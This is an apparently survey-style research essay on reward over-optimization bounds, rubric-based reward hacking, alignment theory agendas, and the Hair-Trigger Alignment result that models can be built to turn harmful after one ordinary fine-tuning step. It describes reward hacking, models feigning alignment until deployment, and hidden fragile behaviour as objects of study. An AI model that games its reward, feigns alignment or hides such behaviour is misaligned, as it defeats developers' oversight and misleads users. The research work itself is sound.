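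Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, so policy size mattered little. But reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much different methods optimize.

### The same shape under DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was unclear whether the curves would apply to it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The three methods apply different loss functions to the same comparisons. The researchers used seven values of the penalty coefficient to produce a range of divergences. Their gold score was how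 often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

Quality rose and then fell under all three methods. With a loose penalty, models often did best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse. The largest IPO model was an exception and hardly over-optimized.

The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. So the hump also appeared under a new recipe, but the data couldn't show which of the two formulas had carried over, and nobody could have known the constants without training the models first.

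### Deriving a bound with no algorithm in it

PPO and DPO both get their information about quality from a limited set of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues used this fact to prove a theorem that gives a clean formula for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Gao and colleagues had earlier varied that amount without finding such a formula.

Each response in a large pool of possible responses has a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses, and the pairs are chosen without knowing the qualities or the prompt. The base policy picks a relevant response without regard to quality, so it gets $\mu$ on average. The trained policy can use the comparisons in any way, provided its average KL divergence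 from the base policy is at most $K$. How large can its gain $\Delta$ over $\mu$ be?

There are two separate limits, one from the divergence and one from the data. The limit from the divergence starts with an inequality that holds for any policy $\pi$ and any quantity $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{f}\right].$$

This is the identity behind the Bayesian theorem about KL penalties, with one term dropped. We set $f = t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the quality of the chosen response and $t$ is any positive number that takes the place of the theorem's $1/\beta$. The developer set $\beta$ in the training code, but we choose $t$ in the proof, so it doesn't matter whether training included a penalty.

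For a normal distribution, the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ under the base policy is $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. The inequality becomes $t\Delta \le K + t^2\sigma^2/2$, or

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

For the limit from the data, note that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The best conceivable policy would know the exact quality of every relevant response in the data and pick the best, or fall back on an average one if they were all bad. Call its gain $Z$. Since $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over those responses, its average is at most $(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Taking logarithms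 and choosing the best $t$ as before gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$. The smaller of the two limits applies:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Suppose σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 300,000. Then $2pM$ is 6,000 and its logarithm is about 8.7. A policy 2 nats from its base can gain at most 2, and one 4.5 nats away can gain at most 3. Past 8.7 nats, the data limit the gain to about 4.2 however far the policy moves. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that limit only to about 4.7, and doubling it from 4.2 would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons.

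These are ceilings, and a real policy may get nowhere near them. Even the policy with perfect knowledge would average about 3.7 here, because that is the expected maximum of 6,000 draws from a normal distribution. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a policy that come within a factor of √2 of the ceiling as the amount of data grows without limit. They compare every pair in a small set of responses to get a full ranking, and the policy picks the best of a random subset of the relevant ones. At M = 300,000 and p = 0.01, their formula for this policy gives only about 2.0, so at realistic sizes the theorem's ceiling is far above what anyone has shown to be possible.

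### How well the data fit

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of $M$ in a larger version of the 2022 set-up. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used it to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score it reached.

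A straight line in √(ln M) explained nearly all the variation in these peaks. It still explained 95 to 96% when realistic noise changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy without noise, it explained 99.2%, while a line in √M explained 80% and a line in M explained 57%.

This is strong evidence that returns to preference data diminish very fast, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Plain ln M explained 99.0% in the same case, and the difference was not statistically significant, though the square root did significantly better for the two larger proxies without noise. Each fit also had a free slope and intercept, so the experiments tested the shape of the curve but not the height of the ceiling. All the policies came from selecting or reweighting the base policy's responses, not from reinforcement learning, for which Gao and colleagues had found a different curve.

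### Which assumptions mention training

The bound contains no algorithm, loss function, penalty or reward model size. Some of its assumptions still concern the recipe, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Needed for | Does it concern the training procedure? |
|---|---|---|
| The quality of the base policy's responses has no heavier tails than a normal distribution | Both limits | No |
| Comparisons reveal nothing about responses outside the compared pairs | Data limit | No |
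| A prompt makes a random fraction p of responses relevant | Data limit | No |
| Comparisons are the only source of information about quality | Data limit | Yes, the source of reward |
| The developer chose the pairs without knowing the qualities | Data limit | Yes, when and how labels are collected |

If we take μ and σ from the base policy's own responses, the divergence limit requires only the assumption about tails, not an exact normal distribution. Any score between 0 and 1 satisfies that assumption with σ = 1/2, so this half of the theorem applies to checkable answers.

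The second assumption is the most doubtful, because developers train reward models to generalize to responses that nobody compared. Taken literally, the theorem predicts no gain on a response outside the data, but in the experiments the proxies produced large gains on new prompts and responses. The good fit therefore suggests that real preference data behave like the model in one respect, but it doesn't show that the model's assumptions are true.

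An upper bound also doesn't guarantee that training will help. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) showed that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get a very high proxy reward while diverging only slightly from the base policy and gaining nothing in true quality. Suppose the base policy gives some worthless response once in a million attempts, and the proxy mistakenly scores it 1,000. Raising that response's probability to 1% adds only about 0.08 nats of divergence but increases the average proxy reward by 10. The paper's remedy is a bounded or light-tailed reward. Checkers that mark answers right or wrong already give bounded rewards.

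### When fresh labels keep arriving

In RLVR, a program labels every response the policy samples throughout training. This breaks both of the table's assumptions about the recipe, because each label applies to a single response and that response comes from the current policy. The labelled responses improve as the policy does, so the proof can no longer treat them as a random draw from the pool. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of data collection to future work, so for now a developer using a checker can rely only on the divergence limit.

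The difference could be large. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies if a developer splits training into $k$ rounds and fits a new reward model on fresh labels in each:

$$R = d\,(a - b\ln d + b\ln k).$$

By this formula the peak is $k$ times as high, because every round contributes a full peak. Ten rounds would multiply the peak by ten, whereas collecting ten times as much data in advance raises it from 4.2 to 4.7 in the example. The formula assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test this extrapolation, and they expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds. But if it is even roughly right, the timing of labels matters more than their number, and the data limit applies to developers who label once and then optimize, which few did in 2026.

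### Long reasoning makes K very large

That leaves the divergence limit, which is only useful when $K$ is small. For a reward of 0 or 1, the gain in accuracy is at most √(K/2). Accuracy can't rise by more than 1, and the bound reaches 1 when $K$ is 2 nats, so it adds no information from that point on.

Published figures for $K$ are hard to compare. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trained models to be more factual, reports a KL divergence that levelled off at about 0.005. Training code often logs an average per token, and 0.005 per token would be 5 nats over a 1,000-token response. If the figure is instead the total for a whole response, the policy barely changed. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the developers periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent snapshot of the model, so their KL penalty no longer measured divergence from the original base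 model.

Measurements at individual tokens are more helpful. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, to compare a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by RLVR. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of token positions under DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at more than 98% under a more conservative method. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that the KL divergence per token is largest at the start of a response and falls sharply afterwards.

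$K$ can be large even when the changes at most tokens are small, because the divergence of a whole response is the sum over its tokens. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, report enough to calculate a minimum $K$ for one case. They had Qwen3-4B-Base answer competition mathematics problems, but wherever its most likely next token differed from that of its RLVR-trained counterpart, they inserted the trained model's most likely token. These insertions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%. The trained model scored 19.3%, so the insertions recovered 90% of the benefit of training.

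An inserted token is never the base model's most likely token, so the base model gives it a probability of at most 1/2. Inserting it with certainty therefore adds at least ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the divergence from the base model. The responses averaged 6,217 tokens, which means about 250 insertions per response and a total of at least 170 nats. The trained model may be closer to the base model or further away. At 170 nats, the upper bound on the gain in accuracy is about 9, which is uninformative because the gain can't exceed 1.

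If every problem had the base model's average accuracy of 10%, the same improvement would require only about 0.03 nats of divergence. Nearly all of the divergence came from changes to how the model writes and reasons that were not strictly necessary for the improvement. Some changes were much more effective than others. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the benefit. Even if reinforcement learning stays closer to the base policy than SFT does, as Shenfeld and colleagues found, the distance over a long response can be too large for the theorem to be useful.

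A developer could keep $K$ low with a penalty, but this can limit how much the model improves. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the developers of the reasoning model Skywork-OR1 tried such a penalty and left it out because the divergence soon fell toward zero and the scores stopped improving.

### A newer reward: rubrics

For tasks without a checkable answer, many developers now write a rubric for each prompt, a weighted list of criteria such as "mentions that urgent imaging is required". A language model judges which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the weighted fraction met. Rubric rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a single extreme score can't dominate the average as in the heavy-tailed example. Neither the 2022 curves nor the 2026 data limit was derived for rubric rewards.

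*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still found a rise and fall when training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical rubrics, with a weaker judge providing the reward and a stronger one the gold score. On a separate medical benchmark, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. In science, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Dropping a random half of the criteria at each step, so that no criterion was a permanent target, reduced the fall in science to 16 points. The paper tracked training steps rather than KL, so the results support the rise and fall but don't test either formula.

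Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They measured the judge's mistakes as the share of criteria the training judge newly marked as satisfied that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With a weak judge in medicine, this share grew from 39% to 65% during training. It rose by a similar amount for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which fits the 2022 finding that policy size matters little. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

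The gaps in the rubric remained even with the strong judge. Using the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's responses on 86% of medical prompts. Comparing overall quality without the rubric, the same panel preferred those of the model from before training on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded including something, and only about 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults.

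No result in this line of work covers that failure yet. In both Gao's and Aouad's experiments, the gold model that supplied the labels also defined true quality, so the labels could be noisy or too few but could not measure the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study. For rubrics, the data limit would at best bound the gain in what the rubric measures.

### What generality costs

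A result can be more informative if it assumes more. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that training reaches the optimum of the KL-penalized objective. It also assumes that the proxy assigns the same set of scores as the true reward, but may give them to the wrong responses. The paper proves that $K$ then depends only on the penalty coefficient, while the true reward depends on which responses the proxy misranks.

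Suppose true quality is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy, so that it averages 0.5, and consider a policy 0.65 nats away. If the proxy ranks every response correctly, average quality rises to 0.81. If it ranks them in exactly the reverse order, quality falls to 0.19. If it reverses only the better half, quality rises to 0.63, but then drops to 0.55 as the policy moves on to 2 nats. This is the hump again, and it occurs because errors among the highest-scoring responses come to dominate as optimization continues. Following a remedy suggested by the theorem, the researchers refined their rubrics by comparing excellent responses with one another, and over-optimization set in later. The theorem's extra content depends on two assumptions about training, and a recipe without a penalty breaks one of them.

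The general bound permits all three outcomes, since it depends only on σ, K, p and M. These four numbers stay the same if we swap any two responses that are equally good and equally likely under the base policy. One might be an honest answer, and the other an equally useful answer from a model that is pretending to be aligned until deployment. Any theorem that predicts which one the model will learn has to distinguish between them, so it needs an assumption about their content or about the tendencies of the training process.

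Experiments with known flaws show how much such a bound omits. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased a rubric judge by adding a bonus of 0.5 for one irrelevant feature. On instruction-following tasks, the model started to exploit a bonus for particular words at around step 116 and a bonus for praising its own answer at around step 478, but it never learned to exploit a bonus for phrases of blessing. The bonus was the same size each time. The difference seemed to depend on how often the feature already accompanied good answers early in training, which none of the bound's four quantities measures.

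A small divergence can still rule out some behaviour. If the base policy does something harmful in one response out of a million, then a policy 1 nat away on the same prompts can do it in at most about 10% of responses, whatever the recipe. At 8.7 nats, where the data limit took over in the example, a policy could do in every response something that its base did once in 6,000 responses, and at 170 nats, something that its base did once in $10^{73}$.

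## Choosing how general a theory should be

The over-optimization bound applies to many training recipes partly because it doesn't depend on what responses contain, and for the same reason it can't be used to predict a model's goals. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*, an essay on choosing an alignment research agenda, describes this trade-off for the whole field. Each extra assumption about future AI systems lets researchers prove or measure more, but the assumption may turn out to be false.

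The table starts with the theories that assume least. Its last row is a fallback for systems that fit none of them.

| Approach | What it assumes about future systems | What it could predict about goals |
|---|---|---|
| Theories of agency and abstraction | They predict their environment well or achieve goals competently | Which concepts a goal could refer to |
| Theories of neural network learning | They are neural networks trained by gradient descent | Which solutions are easy to learn, though not yet in terms of goals |
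| Limits on black-box testing | They are networks with spare parameters, and someone will update them | Nothing, but it shows which evidence about goals is insufficient |
| The data-shaping view | Their training data determine what they learn | Whether training favours a simple unintended goal over the intended one |
| Reusing questions and experiments | Researchers can train and test them | Nothing in advance |

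### Agency and abstraction

Some alignment researchers study agents in general, including language models, animals and systems that nobody has built. One of them, John Wentworth, publishes a research plan at the end of most years. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) proposes first understanding agency and abstraction well enough to read a network's internal concepts reliably. The second step is to find a concept among them that would make a good goal and direct the system's own planning toward it, which Wentworth calls retargeting the search.

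Wentworth doesn't expect events to follow this plan exactly, so he tries to work on problems that block many different plans. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) gives the example of trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940. Quick prototyping and ways to see the electric fields inside a material would have helped with many possible designs. A problem that blocks many of the plans we have thought of is likely to block others that we haven't, so work on it is likely to stay useful when training methods change in ways nobody planned for.

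Wentworth chose to work on natural abstraction, the problem of which concepts many different minds will form in the same environment, and why. The standard example is a gas, where collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time only the energy, the number of particles and the volume are useful for prediction. A human and a superintelligence would both rely on these quantities, however differently their minds work.

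Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when such agreement is certain. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two distant chunks of gas. Each agent has an internal variable that explains everything the chunks have in common, so that once we know the variable, one chunk gives no further information about the other. The first agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the second's, whatever variable the second uses, if and only if it can work out its own variable from either chunk alone.

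Temperature meets this condition. Each chunk reveals it, so any variable that explains everything the chunks have in common must determine it. The condition is also necessary. The second agent could use the complete state of either chunk as its variable, so the first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's only if each chunk alone determines it. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result still holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

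This theorem would hold under any change in post-training, because none of its assumptions are about training. But it concerns only which concepts two minds share, and a model could lie even if its concept of honesty translated perfectly into ours.

Other theorems at this level assume that the agent is competent. *General agents contain world models* (2025) considers agents that can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals nearly as well as possible. Such an agent must have learned an accurate model of its environment, meaning that an algorithm can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that the error bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for goals that chain $n$ steps, so making goals four times as long halves the bound. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves related results for average performance and finds that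 competence guarantees only the internal structure that the chosen tasks test.

We have to tell the algorithm which goal the agent is pursuing. As *Math for AI safety* points out, the same behaviour can result from many combinations of goals and beliefs. An agent that walks away from a door may want what is behind it but believe the door is locked, or may believe the door is open but want to avoid what is behind it. We can therefore learn a good deal from these theorems about what a capable system must know, but almost nothing about what it will try to do.

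Commenters on the 2025 update doubted both steps of the plan. One recommended studying particular words and concepts in detail first, and compared Wentworth to the Aristotelians, whom Francis Bacon criticized for leaping from a few cases to the most general principles. Another agreed, and thought that asking for the formula for good concepts was like asking for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas.

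The objection casts doubt on how many important concepts satisfy the theorem's conditions, not on the theorem itself. Natural latents do not always exist, and the clearest examples come from physics. The first commenter suspected that concepts such as love and humour come naturally only to minds built like ours. Wentworth plans to test the mathematics on ordinary physical systems, but a theory could work for every gas and circuit and still leave open whether an AI shares our concept of harm. Wentworth also describes a lot of unfinished work, including finding out how minds represent the information that natural latents identify and what laws connect the resulting variables.

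The second step, retargeting the search, depends on how a mind stores its goals. One commenter imagined editing a person on a desert island to work on a chosen problem in number theory for 50 years. The commenter thought an edit could in principle make someone care about the problem for ten minutes, but that their other habits, interests and principles would reassert themselves over the years. Someone replied that people can plan quite well for goals they don't hold, which suggests that planning and goals are separable, at least for short periods. None of the theorems above can settle this disagreement.

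Wentworth's claim about bottlenecks also covers only plans that aren't doomed for other reasons, so it depends on judging which plans are doomed. Anthropic's researchers, for example, improved Claude's conduct with better training data, without needing to translate its internal concepts. Someone who expects such methods to keep working for much stronger systems has less reason to accept that natural abstraction is the bottleneck.

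### Theories of how neural networks learn

*Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* argues for assuming that future systems will be neural networks. This is a reasonable middle position between assuming that they will resemble the language models of 2023, which is too specific, and assuming only that they will be agents of some kind, which is too general. It is also useful for studying inner alignment, which is a problem only for trained systems, not for agents in general.

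The essay gives an example of what such a theory could predict. One hypothesis is that networks learn discrete skills roughly in order of usefulness. If so, and if a small set of skills were enough for general intelligence, a network should learn those skills early, so a sudden jump late in training would be unlikely. Other researchers dispute findings of this kind, but experiments on existing networks can test them.

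A commenter objected that human values must also survive later transitions, such as an aligned network writing a successor that works on quite different principles. The objection is fair, and it limits how far ahead this approach can apply. So far, though, the assumption has held up much better than any particular recipe, since gradient descent did nearly all the learning in every major recipe from 2022 to 2026.

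Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is already emerging. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with physics, because it predicts average quantities over the course of training without tracking every weight.

Their best practical example is choosing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Suppose a neuron adds up $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and a training step changes every weight by about the learning rate $\eta$, as is roughly true of the Adam optimizer. The gradient sets the sign of each change so that they all push the sum the same way, so the sum moves by an amount proportional to $\eta n$. A learning rate that works well at width 256 would move the sum 16 times as far at width 4,096 and could make training unstable. Dividing the learning rate by the width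 removes the problem.

The maximal update parameterization, or µP, extends this reasoning to the whole network. It writes the learning rate as

$$\eta = \eta_0 \cdot (\text{width})^c$$

and chooses the exponent $c$, along with the scale of the initial weights, so that training keeps changing the network's internal features at any width without blowing up. In the example above, $c = -1$. Only $\eta_0$ remains to be tuned, and developers can tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Simon and colleagues show results for transformers of different widths trained on a collection of Wikipedia text. With standard settings, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider. With µP it stayed nearly constant.

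Alignment theorists would like to have this kind of success, in which a calculation made in advance saves developers expensive experiments. Simon and colleagues acknowledge the calculation's limits. The mathematics describes networks of infinite width and does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes. The calculation also depends on how the optimizer sizes its steps, so a developer who replaces Adam has to work out the exponents again. But it assumes nothing about where the reward comes from or how many stages training has, which are the parts of the recipe that changed most.

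There is also evidence of universal phenomena, meaning behaviour that recurs across quite different systems. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models. If very different systems behave alike, the explanation is presumably something they share, and a theory of what they share would still hold when other features change. However, how much the representations appear to converge depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

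Simon and colleagues reply to five objections from sceptics:

- Researchers have looked for a theory for decades without finding one.
- Large language models are too complex.
- Only high-level behaviour matters.
- The field needs a theory of data instead.
- AI will work out the theory before people do.

None of the five is that training methods change too fast. The closest they come to addressing that concern is their discussion of universality. They note that deep learning has never used a single training method, and they list as an open problem the sense in which models trained differently learn similar representations. They write that a precise solution would give confidence that theory developed for one model transfers to many others. Such a solution would be a good answer to the problem of changing training methods, but it doesn't exist yet.

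Two further gaps matter for alignment. The paper's basic description of training assumes a fixed dataset, and the paper also lists as an open problem whether its solvable models can be usefully applied to reinforcement learning. Simon and colleagues compare the study of networks to physics, biology and psychology, and place a model's goals in psychology, the level furthest from learning mechanics. They expect interpretability, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks, to connect the two. Learning mechanics could eventually explain why one solution is easier to learn than another, but someone would still have to identify which solution amounts to a bad goal.

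### The view that alignment methods shape data

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make a more specific assumption in *You Are What You Eat*. They argue that fine-tuning, RLHF, DPO and other current alignment methods all work by changing the effective distribution of training data. The data shape the structures that form inside the model, and these structures determine how it behaves in new situations. On this view, a new algorithm matters less than it seems to, because it is only another way of changing the data.

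They use singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that applies to neural networks, to show how training could favour the wrong goal. Imagine two solutions, an intended one and a simpler one that takes a shortcut. Let $\ell$ be a solution's average loss per example and $\lambda$ a measure of its complexity. After $n$ examples, the odds that Bayesian learning favours the simple solution are approximately given by

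$$\ln(\text{odds}) \approx (\lambda_{\text{intended}} - \lambda_{\text{simple}})\ln n - (\ell_{\text{simple}} - \ell_{\text{intended}})\,n.$$

The first term rewards simplicity and grows slowly with the amount of data, while the second penalizes errors and grows in proportion to it. If the difference in complexity is 10 and the shortcut's loss is 0.01 higher per example, learning favours the shortcut until about 9,100 examples. If the shortcut's loss is only 0.001 higher, learning favours it until about 117,000.

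When the two solutions have the same loss, the second term disappears and more data only strengthens the preference for the simpler one. A model that behaves well only until deployment is an example of this case. The formula predicts which goal would win only if we know which is simpler, and the theory doesn't determine that for a large language model.

Gradient descent isn't Bayesian learning, either, and a commenter on Wentworth's update explained why this could matter. Bayesian learning in effect compares every possible setting of the weights, whereas gradient descent uses only information about settings near the current one. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place, gradient descent will practically never find it. If the parts can be learned in groups of at most 50, each useful on its own, the time needed depends mainly on the largest group. What a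 network learns therefore depends on the path training takes as well as on the final score of each solution. The formula may still be a useful guide in some cases, because Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments in which small transformers moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one, as it suggests.

Training in which the model generates its own data is a harder test of the claim that "the data shape the model." In supervised fine-tuning, the cause and effect are clear because the developer chooses the text. In RLVR, the model writes the text, while the developer chooses the problems and the checker. Two models given the same problems and checker will learn from different responses, and the difference grows as each trains on its own successes. In the experiment with a mixture of two characters, for instance, which character took over depended on what the model had learned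 before reinforcement learning began.

If we keep the view by counting everything the model samples as part of its data, then the data depend partly on the model, and we can't use them to predict the model without also modelling how it changes. The formula above also assumes independent examples from a fixed distribution. On-policy distillation has the same problems, because the model being trained generates the text.

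Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that in reinforcement learning the model also shapes the data distribution, and that any foundational theory will have to account for this with statistics for examples that aren't independent. Until someone develops such a theory, the data-shaping view is most useful for pretraining, midtraining and SFT. Those stages can have large effects on a model's values, as the studies of alignment pretraining found, but in most 2026 recipes they are no longer the final stages of training.

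### Why testing a fixed model is not enough

A general negative result is easier to prove than a general positive one, because a single counterexample is enough to show that no guarantee exists. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) proves such a result about black-box tests, in which an evaluator sees only a model's outputs.

A model is statically aligned if it produces none of a set of forbidden pairs, each made up of a question and an unacceptable answer. It is robustly aligned, for a given set of update data, if it still produces none after one step of gradient descent on that data, whatever the step size. The theorem is that static alignment does not imply robust alignment, and that no black-box test, even with unlimited questions, can distinguish a robustly aligned model from one that is only statically aligned. This holds for any choice of forbidden pairs and update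 data, however harmless the data.

The proof uses the fact that different weights can compute the same function. For example, a model that multiplies its input by two weights in turn returns the input unchanged whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1, so no test of outputs can distinguish the two versions. Suppose each version takes one gradient step on an example with input 1, where the learning rate times the gradient with respect to the output is 0.01. Each weight then falls by 0.01 times the other weight. In the first version, both weights become 0.99, so the model multiplies its input by about 0.98. In the second, the weight of 10 barely changes but the weight of 0.1 falls to zero, so the model returns zero for every input.

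The same trick offers far more freedom in a network with many hidden neurons. Bakman and colleagues multiply one layer by an invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse, which leaves every output the same. They choose the matrix so that one step on the given data makes the network produce a forbidden answer. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers a network can hide this way can grow in proportion to its number of spare parameters.

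The theorem assumes only that the model has enough spare parameters, that the update uses gradient descent, and that some mild technical conditions hold to rule out degenerate cases. It applies regardless of how the developer trained the model. Under these assumptions, for each set of update data, there is a fragile model that looks identical to a safe one. This doesn't imply that ordinary training produces such models, or that a single model would be fragile under every update.

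To test whether real language models can behave like this, the researchers built fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model to behave well with its current weights and badly after a simulated training step on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples from the Alpaca dataset. They did this for three kinds of bad behaviour. The table gives the results for the fragile Llama models. The middle column uses the Alpaca examples the models were built with, and the last column uses school mathematics problems.

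| Measure | Before update | After one step on Alpaca | After one step on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 95% | 9% | 92% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 55% | 6% | 55% |
| Score for revealing facts it should have forgotten | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The original Llama model hardly changed after any of these updates. The hidden behaviour usually appeared after a step on different Alpaca examples, and often after a step on another instruction dataset, but mostly not after a step on mathematics. With steps a tenth as large, the researchers could not build a model that passed the tests before the update and failed them afterwards. In a separate experiment, the number of random sequences the researchers could hide in a model rose roughly in line with the number of parameters they trained.

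These models did not exactly match the originals, so a thorough enough test might have caught them. Bakman and colleagues reply that someone building a fragile model could train it on any fixed benchmark. They leave open whether such extreme fragility ever arises naturally.

Each stage of post-training is an update, so good test results before distillation do not guarantee good behaviour after it. The theorem does not prevent the developer from testing again after the last stage. The problem is harder for models that keep learning during use, or whose users download the weights and fine-tune them, because there may be no one to repeat the tests after those updates. Evaluators who want assurance in advance need access to the weights or a training method that provably prevents this kind of fragility.

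### Carrying over questions and experiments

Christiano's argument for prosaic alignment is weaker if the systems that matter most differ greatly from today's. They might learn mainly by updating a memory bank instead of their weights, or combine a network with a symbolic program, or learn to pursue goals before they learn much about the world. Theorems about language model training might not apply to any of these systems, but researchers could still reuse the questions and experiments they had developed.

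Some methods should transfer almost unchanged. Behavioural tests for deception or dangerous capabilities need only a system's inputs and outputs, so researchers could reuse them, and much of the software that runs them, on any system that accepts the same tasks. Experiments that deliberately create a problem need little more than a way to train the system. Researchers could train it to have a hidden goal and ask auditors to find the goal, or train it in an environment where cheating earns reward and observe what else changes.

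Interpretability methods that break a network's activity into a few active components at a time also have a reasonable chance of still working when training methods change, because any system with broad knowledge needs only a little of it for a given task, whatever its architecture. If different systems also form similar concepts, as both Wentworth and Simon et al. hope, researchers might be able to translate a new system's concepts into those of a language model they already understand.

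Research on written reasoning transfers badly because a different kind of AI may not write out its reasoning. A less obvious problem is that a test can still run on a new system but no longer measure the same thing. A questionnaire that reliably identifies flattering language models might predict nothing about another system's behaviour. A flaw that researchers train into a system may also differ from one that develops naturally, and the difference could be larger in an unfamiliar architecture. Researchers would therefore need to check each measure against how the new system behaves before relying on it.

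Even among language models, experimental designs have stayed useful longer than their results. Later researchers adapted Gao and colleagues' over-optimization experiment to DPO and to rubric rewards, and OpenAI reused the materials of the alignment pretraining study with a new training recipe. In each case, the researchers could ask the same question but had to measure the answer again.

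## Asking developers to adopt training that is easier to analyse

Theorists can also ask developers to change a training method so that existing results apply to it or can be tested on it. Recording more about a training run takes storage and means giving up some secrecy. Leaving out a training signal means losing whatever improvement it would have brought. Replacing a whole method may make the model less capable, which hurts the developer most when competitors keep the old one.

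### Recording and reporting

Some results are hard to apply only because a number is missing or ambiguous. For example, a reported KL divergence could be per token or per response. Keeping a few kinds of records would resolve many of these cases.

| Record | What a theorist could test with it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints from before and after every stage, including each teacher | Which stage introduced a disposition, and whether a different order would have changed it |
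| KL divergence in nats for whole responses, with its direction, the prompts and the reference checkpoint | Whether the over-optimization bound is informative, and which rare behaviours cannot have become common |
| Rewards and sampled responses at regular intervals | Whether a trait spread because it earned more reward |
| The order of stages, the penalty coefficient, what the scorer could see and whether the scorer changed | Whether a theorem's assumptions hold |

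Suppose a finished model deceives users in 3% of test conversations. If the checkpoint after SFT deceives them in 0.1% and the chat teacher in 3%, the model probably learned to deceive from that teacher. A theorist could also restart from a checkpoint and change a single later stage, as researchers can already do with Olmo 3. This is the most direct way to test a claim about the order of stages.

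Stored checkpoints also allow tests that nobody had thought of during training. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any model that was current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when it was released, because the benchmark for it did not exist yet.

Logged rewards would let researchers check explanations that are now mostly verbal. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. A simple calculation shows the kind of data this needs. Suppose each training step changes a response's probability in proportion to the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If a fraction $p$ of responses have a trait, and they earn $r_1$ on average while the rest earn $r_0$, one step changes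 the fraction by

$$\Delta p = \eta\, p(1-p)(r_1 - r_0),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A trait that earns no extra reward should stay equally common. If the logs show it spreading anyway, the cause is something else, such as training on one kind of response changing how the model writes another.

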